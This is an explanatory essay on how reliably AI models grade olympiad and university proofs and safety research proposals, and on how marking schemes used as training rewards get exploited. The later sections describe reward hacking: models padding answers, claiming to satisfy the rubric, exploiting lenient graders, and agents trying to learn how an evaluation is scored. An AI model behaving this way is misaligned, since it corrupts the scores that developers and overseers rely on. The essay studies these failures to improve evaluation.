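Olympiad coordinators don't mark scripts without a scheme, so that test may be harder than it needs to be. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much a scheme helps. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions by three AI models. Five people with national olympiad or similar experience marked the solutions from 0 to 7. On the 41% of solutions that more than one of them marked, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

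The table shows how o3's marks compared with theirs:

| What o3 received besides the solution and problem | Average error | Within one point | Average over-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to the problem | 1.68 points | 49.5% | 0.92 points |
| Reference solution | 1.33 points | 65.3% | 0.48 points |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 points | 72.8% | −0.38 points |
| Both | 0.96 points | 76.5% | −0.01 points |

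The marking scheme reduced the average error more than the reference solution did for all six models in the study. For DeepSeek-R1, the reference solution cut the error from 2.84 to 2.74 points, while the marking scheme cut it to 1.30. Only o3 had a smaller error when given both than when given the scheme alone.

A marking scheme seems to help mainly by showing how far a solution has got. When o3 graded without a scheme or a reference solution, it overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. A grader that can't tell which steps the proof needs can mistake a page of true statements for progress.

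An AI model wrote the marking schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The experts then used the same schemes for their own marking. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its marks moved further from the experts'. So part of the benefit of a scheme comes from sharing the human markers' conventions, not from understanding the proof better.

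The best instructions depended on the model. With both documents, o3 did better when it was allowed to give equal credit for a valid alternative approach, with an average error of 0.96 points instead of 1.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it was told to follow the scheme literally (1.23 instead of 1.34). Weaker graders may need a rigid scheme, just as inexperienced examiners need a checklist.

Ma and colleagues combined o3, both documents, the flexible instructions and five runs into a system called ProofGrader. Taking the median of the five marks reduced the average error to 0.93 points. The team read 50 of the solutions on which at least two runs had missed the human mark by two points or more. The system had sometimes rewarded a solution for matching the structure of the marking scheme, even though the solution's central claim was false, and sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing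 detail. It was also sometimes too strict, deducting points twice for one flaw or requiring a justification for every tiny step.

They then tested whether marks from 0 to 7 are more useful than a pass or fail. For each of 29 problems, o3 wrote 16 proofs and a grader chose the one it judged best. The proofs that ProofGrader chose had an average human mark of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a pass/fail grader and 4.62 for always choosing the best proof. A pass/fail grader can't choose between two proofs that both pass or both fail. ProofGrader also had the marking scheme and five runs, so the scale probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

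When nobody has written a marking scheme, a model can make one. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) first had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO problems without any help. Its marks had a correlation of 0.67 with human marks, but they were off by an average of 2.3 points, and only 32% were within one point of the human ones. Giving every solution the most common mark would have put 56% within one point. The model could recognise a complete proof, but it almost never gave less than 3, so it couldn't distinguish a little progress from none.

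Mahdavi and colleagues then gave the model several correct solutions to each problem. It picked the ones most like the work it was marking, broke them into main steps, divided the 7 points among those steps to make a marking scheme, and marked the work against it. The weighted kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.73, and the average error fell to 1.3 points. With the correct solutions but no marking scheme, the weighted kappa was only 0.42. Averaging several unaided marks didn't consistently improve the grading, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain.

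### Leniency at university level

University mathematics rarely comes with olympiad-style marking schemes. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 problems from ten fields and had five AI models write proofs. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI graders then marked the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

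| Marker | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in their rows.)

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is close to the experts' only because its mistakes partly cancel out. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts failed and failed about 8 that they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69, but it passed more than a third of the flawed proofs.

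Leniency also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low, apparently because it penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that experts take for granted. A single correction for leniency would therefore make some marks less accurate. Llama 4 Maverick and another lenient grader also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

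GPT-5.2 Pro marked everything a second time with a course-specific rubric that penalised students for using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its correlation with the experts hardly changed, at 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions won't fix these graders. This is consistent with the ProofBench result, because GPT-5.2 Pro had a rubric both times, while the largest gain in ProofBench came from having a scheme at all. The experts had marked only by the first rubric, so even a perfect grader might have agreed with them less under the second.

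It is less clear whether models favour their own work. In ProofBench, Gemini overmarked its own solutions by an average of 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly undermarked o3's. But Gonzalez and colleagues found a negligible effect after allowing for the quality of the proofs and each grader's strictness. It is safer not to let a model mark its own work until someone has tested that model for this bias.

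### Research proposals

Experts can usually point to the error in a bad proof, but it is harder to do this for a research proposal because nobody knows yet how the research would turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals in sets of three, each set answering a single question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They had 90 minutes to score five sets, then an hour to discuss them with a partner and revise their scores.

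At first, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences in which a researcher was strongly confident, but these made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of them. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

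The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. So the scores alone don't show that any model can do the task. The evidence is slightly better for Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time.

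Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could match the researchers.

A score well below 50% can mean that a model is consistently using the wrong criterion. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they had instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

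Some models could also have agreed with the researchers for a bad reason. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of earlier preferences, the models often looked for techniques that a particular researcher seemed to like. A model could make the right choice this way without judging whether the proposal was good.

### What expert labels can establish

The researchers' choices aren't an answer key. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

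*a*² + (1 − *a*)²,

which is 77% if *a* is about 87%. A perfect judge would agree with the researchers only 87% of the time, and a model that agrees 60% of the time would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time.

But the researchers may not be independent. If they all overrate a fashionable method, they will agree often and be right less than 87% of the time. More discussion could make this worse, because a persuasive researcher can talk a partner into the wrong choice. Baig and colleagues reduced this problem by checking each choice against researchers from a different pair.

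The labels also reflect quick judgments, since each researcher had about 18 minutes for three proposals before the discussion. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that this sort of setup gives judges too few resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems right if the aim is to decide which project to fund, but it matters less if the aim is to predict a colleague's first reaction.

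Another approach is to wait and grade the outcome. *TastyBench* ranks research papers by how quickly they collect citations, so it doesn't need experts. Citation speed is an imperfect measure because it favours practical improvements that many other researchers can use. A careful study showing that a popular safety method doesn't work might get few citations and still prevent a serious mistake.

Expert labels are therefore good evidence about whether a model can predict experts' confident opinions, but much weaker evidence about who is right when the model and the experts disagree. To find that out, someone would have to carry out some of the disputed projects, including ones the experts disliked.

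### A test with planted errors

Testers know exactly where an error is if they insert it themselves. Suppose a sound proof shows that *n*² is divisible by 6 and concludes that *n* is too. A tester changes both 6s to 12s, which makes the inference invalid. If the rest of the proof only needs *n* to be divisible by 6, the error is recoverable, because that still follows from *n*² being divisible by 12. If the proof needs *n* to be divisible by 12, the error may be fatal. The tester records the error's location and severity before any grader reads the proof.

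Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, chose a target mark for each and planted errors that should lead to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts checked the 48 resulting solutions, and the weighted kappa between their marks was 0.76. None of the 14 AI graders reached 0.70, even with the scheme and a reference solution. Without either, the best grader reached 0.53.

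They also had an AI model plant errors, which is much cheaper. In a sample of 50 of these solutions, about 83% of the intended marks were within one point of the experts'. But these solutions were somewhat easier for the AI graders to mark than the ones with errors planted by people. A good test should therefore include natural errors that experts have located, as well as planted ones.

Ospanov and colleagues knew where their errors were but scored the graders only on their marks. Separate scores would show what kind of mistake a grader makes. Suppose that step 7 of a proof contains a planted fatal error:

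| Grader's response | Verdict | Location | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the proof because step 7 is false and the rest depends on it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails the proof because the notation in step 2 is ambiguous | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes the proof but suggests a small correction to step 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fails the proof because step 9 doesn't follow | 1 | A person decides | A person decides |

In the last case, step 9 may fail only because it relies on step 7, so the grader may have found the right problem one stage later. It may also have found a real error that the tester missed. Kong and colleagues come closest to this kind of scoring, but they combine the verdict, the location and the quality of the explanation into one four-level score. That score is good for ranking graders but less useful for working out how to improve them.

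The test also needs sound proofs, or a grader could do well by rejecting everything. Some of these should be the original versions of the proofs that were altered to contain errors. The grader would get credit for a pair only if it accepted the original and found the error in the altered copy, so it would be much less likely to get credit by luck.

Other sound proofs should use unusual methods. Luong and colleagues found that their AI grader was sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. GPT-5.5 rejected 94 valid proofs for trivial reasons, which suggests a similar problem. Neither group gives a separate score for unusual proofs. A tester could collect some by asking several mathematicians to solve the same problem without the standard approach.

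People should then review a random sample of the cases where the grader's verdict matched the expected one, as well as the cases where it didn't. The imaginary grader at the start of this section gave 14 wrong verdicts. Someone who checked only those would miss the 12 rejections made for the wrong reason, because they are among the 86 right verdicts. A random sample of 50 of the 86 would contain about seven of them. Ma and colleagues read only solutions on which the marks differed widely. Kong and colleagues did check the reasons behind matching verdicts, but used an AI model to do it.

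Reviewing proofs on which the expert and the AI grader agree can also reveal mistakes in the answer key, since both may have overlooked the same gap. Reviewers should read each proof before they see either verdict.

The test must be fairly large to give precise results. If a grader locates half of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. To compare fatal and recoverable errors with that precision, a tester would need about 100 of each.

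Planted errors could also improve tests of research judgment. A tester could alter a promising safety proposal so that it evaluates a lie detector on the detector's own training examples. Experts may disagree about whether the original project is worth doing, but they should agree that this change makes its results less convincing. A grader that prefers the altered version, or prefers the original without noticing the change, has missed a known flaw. This test wouldn't show whether the grader can recognise an important research question. Checking that would still depend on experts' opinions or on what later research finds.

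## What happens when the graded learn the marking scheme

A marking scheme that ranks this year's olympiad scripts fairly can still do harm, because coaches notice what earned points and next year's scheme will probably be similar. In a vEnhance post, Evan Chen therefore treats grading as a repeated game and calls a scheme exploitable if knowing it gives contestants a reason to do anything except solve as many problems as possible.

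Under the strict scale, knowing the scheme changes very little, because the 1 or 2 points for an unfinished problem usually come from work the contestant was doing anyway. But if many small observations earn points and the points add up, contestants can gain by collecting them instead of attempting a full solution. A newcomer who doesn't expect to solve anything can work through the cases *n* = 1, 2 and 3 without trying to prove the general result. An experienced contestant who doubts they can solve the hardest problem can spend the time looking for easy points.

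In one of Chen's examples, Alice and Bob both see that a geometry problem could in principle be solved with coordinates. Alice realises that the algebra is too long to finish in time and drops the idea. Bob starts anyway, gets stuck after five pages and writes that simplifying gives the desired result. Alice showed better judgment, but if Bob's five pages earned points, coaches would have to train students to start calculations they don't expect to finish.

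### Whether to publish the scheme

Chen used to think that the IMO should obviously publish its marking schemes. Chen expected students to see that there was nothing to hide, stop asking whether they have to prove standard theorems, and go back to studying mathematics. Chen later became hesitant, because a coach who saw that a small observation, like the one in the 2018 sequence problem, earned a point would feel obliged to tell every student about it. The USEMO still publishes its schemes, and Chen believes they can't be exploited.

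Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. Chen points out that someone who has seen 100 schemes by the same person can guess the next one. Team leaders also have to approve the IMO's schemes, so some coaches know them well. Keeping the schemes from everyone else gives those coaches' students an advantage, which seems a good reason to publish even an exploitable scheme.

Generous marking may encourage students who solve few problems, but Chen worries that it also inflates scores.

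### Why training is a stronger form of the same pressure

An IMO contestant gets six scores a year, while a model can get millions in reinforcement learning, which trains it to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more often. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 scored attempts in each, or about 5.3 million in total. If attempts with a certain habit score slightly higher, training strengthens the habit, even if the model never sees the marking scheme or intends to exploit it.

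A popular training algorithm called GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. It gives each one an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

(score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at an olympiad problem score 0 and the other gets 1 point for an easy observation. The one-point attempt's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. A perfect solution worth 7 points would have the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. On a problem that the model can't solve, training may therefore encourage an easy observation as strongly as a full solution. If one of the other attempts solves the problem, the advantage of the one-point attempt drops to about 0.3.

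AI agents may also look for the marking scheme themselves. In August 2026, METR judged that agents in an OpenAI evaluation were mainly trying to learn how it was scored.

### Scoring answers or steps

The alternative to process supervision is outcome supervision, which trains a model only on whether its final answers are right. Developers who use process supervision usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to judge the steps in the first model's reasoning.

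Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, built an early one at DeepMind for school mathematics:

1. Annotators read a model's solution beside a correct one and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer.
2. The researchers labelled all the earlier steps correct, and that step and everything after it incorrect. This gave them 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.
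3. They trained a language model to predict the label after each step.

The reward model helped choose the best of 96 finished solutions. It also guided training by repeatedly choosing the best of 96 possible next steps until a solution was complete. The original model then learned from these solutions.

For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, whose labels showed only whether each solution ended in the right answer.

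| Method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Training on right answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, outcome reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, process reward model chooses | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The top two methods got about the same number of answers right, but the model trained only on answers had faulty reasoning behind many more of them. Its reasoning was faulty in 19.8% of the solutions with right answers. The exact figures are uncertain. That 19.8% would be 7.9% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators objected to it, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

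The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model, and its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. In school arithmetic a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label probably contain much the same information.

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and 800,000 human labels for individual steps. This time process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH benchmark problems.

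### Reasoning models trained on answers

*DeepSeek-R1* weakened the case for scoring steps. Its developers first trained a model, R1-Zero, with simple programs that checked whether an answer was right and in the correct format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models had exploited them and retraining them was expensive. Early in the project, they had also tried process reward models, which score each step. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records two more reasons for abandoning these: steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge.

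This showed that a model can learn to get hard answers right without step scores, but not that the reasoning behind those answers is sound. Mang and colleagues compared a small model trained on answers alone with one rewarded using a rubric for the whole solution. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME. The answer-trained model produced at least one right answer with sound reasoning on 26.7% of the problems, and the rubric-trained model did so on 62.6%. Rubric training also cut unexplained jumps to a right answer by 71%.

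Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main trouble with step scores is adding them up. Suppose a solution has ten safe but unhelpful steps worth 0.5 each and one false step worth −1. Its total is 4, higher than the 3.2 for a correct solution with four steps worth 0.8 each. If each solution is instead given the score of its worst step, the correct one gets 0.8 and the flawed one gets −1.

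When Cheng and colleagues trained models on the sum of their step scores, training collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, without solving the problem. Models trained on the lowest step score matched models trained on final answers in 30% of the training steps. The best model also had answer checks for a tenth of its training problems. Answer checks can fail too, and some runs collapsed within five training steps after the checker accepted long, repetitive solutions.

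Step scores and answer checks can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics in AI, describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

### Marking schemes as rewards

For the training in *Rubrics as Rewards*, AI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

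| What the AI grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No criteria or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, prepared without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written criteria, prepared with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8% |

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the HealthBench test, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That can't explain a relative gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, though this gain is much smaller than the one on HealthBench.

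*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) also tested this method on olympiad proofs, training a model with only 4 billion parameters to write them. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeek-Math-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. It then trained on about 5,000 problems, each with a marking scheme from 0 to 7 prepared by Gemini 3 Pro. A model smaller than Gemini graded the proofs with instructions adapted from ProofGrader.

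| Stage | IMO-Bench proofs | ProofBench proofs | IMO-Bench answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on marks | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With about 22 times as much computation per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

Almost all of the improvement on IMO-Bench proofs before the extra computation came from imitation. On ProofBench, training on marks added 11.6 points. The ten-point rise on short answers is the best evidence that training on marks taught some real mathematics, since the training included no answer-only questions and a style that pleases the grader can't correct a wrong answer.

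By Chen's standard, these schemes can be exploited. A sample scheme from Ma and colleagues splits the 7 points into 1, 2, 2 and 2, and a solution can earn 5 even if its proof of the final lemma is flawed. But the scheme gives nothing for merely stating theorems. Qu and colleagues also removed problems that the original model never solved, where easy points influence training most.

An experienced evaluator on their team read a sample of the finished proofs and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the grader. The AI grader occasionally gave slightly high marks, and it gave one long calculation a much higher mark than it deserved. The review is reassuring, although an outside evaluator would have been better.

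### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when models are rewarded for rubric scores during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong AI grader. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had just started to mark as met.

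With the weak grader, all three panel members rejected 39% of the new medical credits at the start and 65% at the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or inferring a claim the answer never stated.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one 85.8% of the time when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model 78.4% of the time when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

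The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should include, and only 9% was for whether it was true or avoided something bad. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an extreme result of rubric training. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Shortening answers by 42% barely changed the score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the only fault. The method worked well on writing tasks, where two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

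A model can also learn to praise its own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned points by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. On 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers from one trained model got full marks, so the rubric couldn't distinguish between them.

AI models made all the judgments of quality in these studies. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that people would share its overall preferences. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), by contrast, human experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans to the original model's in 70% of their judgments. The evidence that rubric training can lower quality is therefore strong when AI models judge the quality, but much weaker when people do.

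### Fewer and larger items

Developers can look for exploitable items before they train anything. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed under three ways of scoring them:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
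| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised the reward by about a point, so the smallest changes in reward are probably noise. But under the weighted sum, a model could leave out the most important advice, mention one extra medical term and get a much higher reward.

Grouping works because an item earns points only if the response also satisfies the rest of its group, much as half an olympiad problem earns little under 2 + 2 = 7. Suppose a group has three items worth a point each, and a model satisfies each of the first two 20% of the time, independently. Satisfying the third then raises the expected score by 3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.12 points, compared with 1 point if the items were scored separately. If the model satisfies each of the first two 90% of the time, the third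 adds 2.43 points.

The disadvantage is that a weak model gets almost no credit for improving. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) defends detailed rubrics for this reason, and argues that experts should write them so that partial progress remains informative. A developer could start with small items and combine them as the model improves. Qu and colleagues suggest something similar for proofs, with penalties that gradually get stricter.

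### Hidden and changing schemes

Hiding a marking scheme protects it even less from a model in training than from olympiad contestants, because the model can learn what earns points from its scores, without reading the criteria.

Changing the scheme is more promising, but how it is changed matters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a method that, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. If all the criteria have equal weight and the same number remain each time, an answer's average score over many random selections equals its score on the full list. Dropping criteria therefore can't by itself correct a list that omits something important.

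*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training to find qualities that the existing rubric misses, and adds them as new criteria. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, this raised the model's win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. When adjusted for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 31.5%, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers.

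*RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. This is safer than waiting for the model to find the faults, but the model may still find some that nobody anticipated.

### Measures kept out of training

A rubric score can keep rising long after the answers have stopped improving, so the training score alone doesn't show when to stop. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, the training score was still at or near its peak when training ended, although the panel's score had peaked much earlier. On HealthBench, which they also kept out of training, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

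The separate measure has to catch both the training grader's mistakes and anything the rubric leaves out. A stronger grader with the same rubric can catch the mistakes but will miss the omissions, while a judge without the rubric can catch both. Developers should also avoid consulting that judge too often, because keeping whichever of 50 versions it scores highest starts to select for its mistakes.

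A model's stated reasoning is another candidate for this role, since penalising that reasoning can make it less informative.

Human graders are the most valuable check and the most expensive. They should judge each answer as a whole before they see the criteria. In the study of research plans, experts who graded by the rubric leniently accepted an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. The AI graders made a similar mistake.

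People can read a random sample instead of every answer. If 2% of high-scoring answers exploit the scheme, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reader still has to recognise it. Developers should take a new sample after each stage of training, because a clean sample from an early version is weak evidence of how often a later one exploits the scheme. What readers find early on may still be useful later, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs the mix of mistakes hardly changed, even as the number of wrongly credited criteria grew during training with the weak grader.
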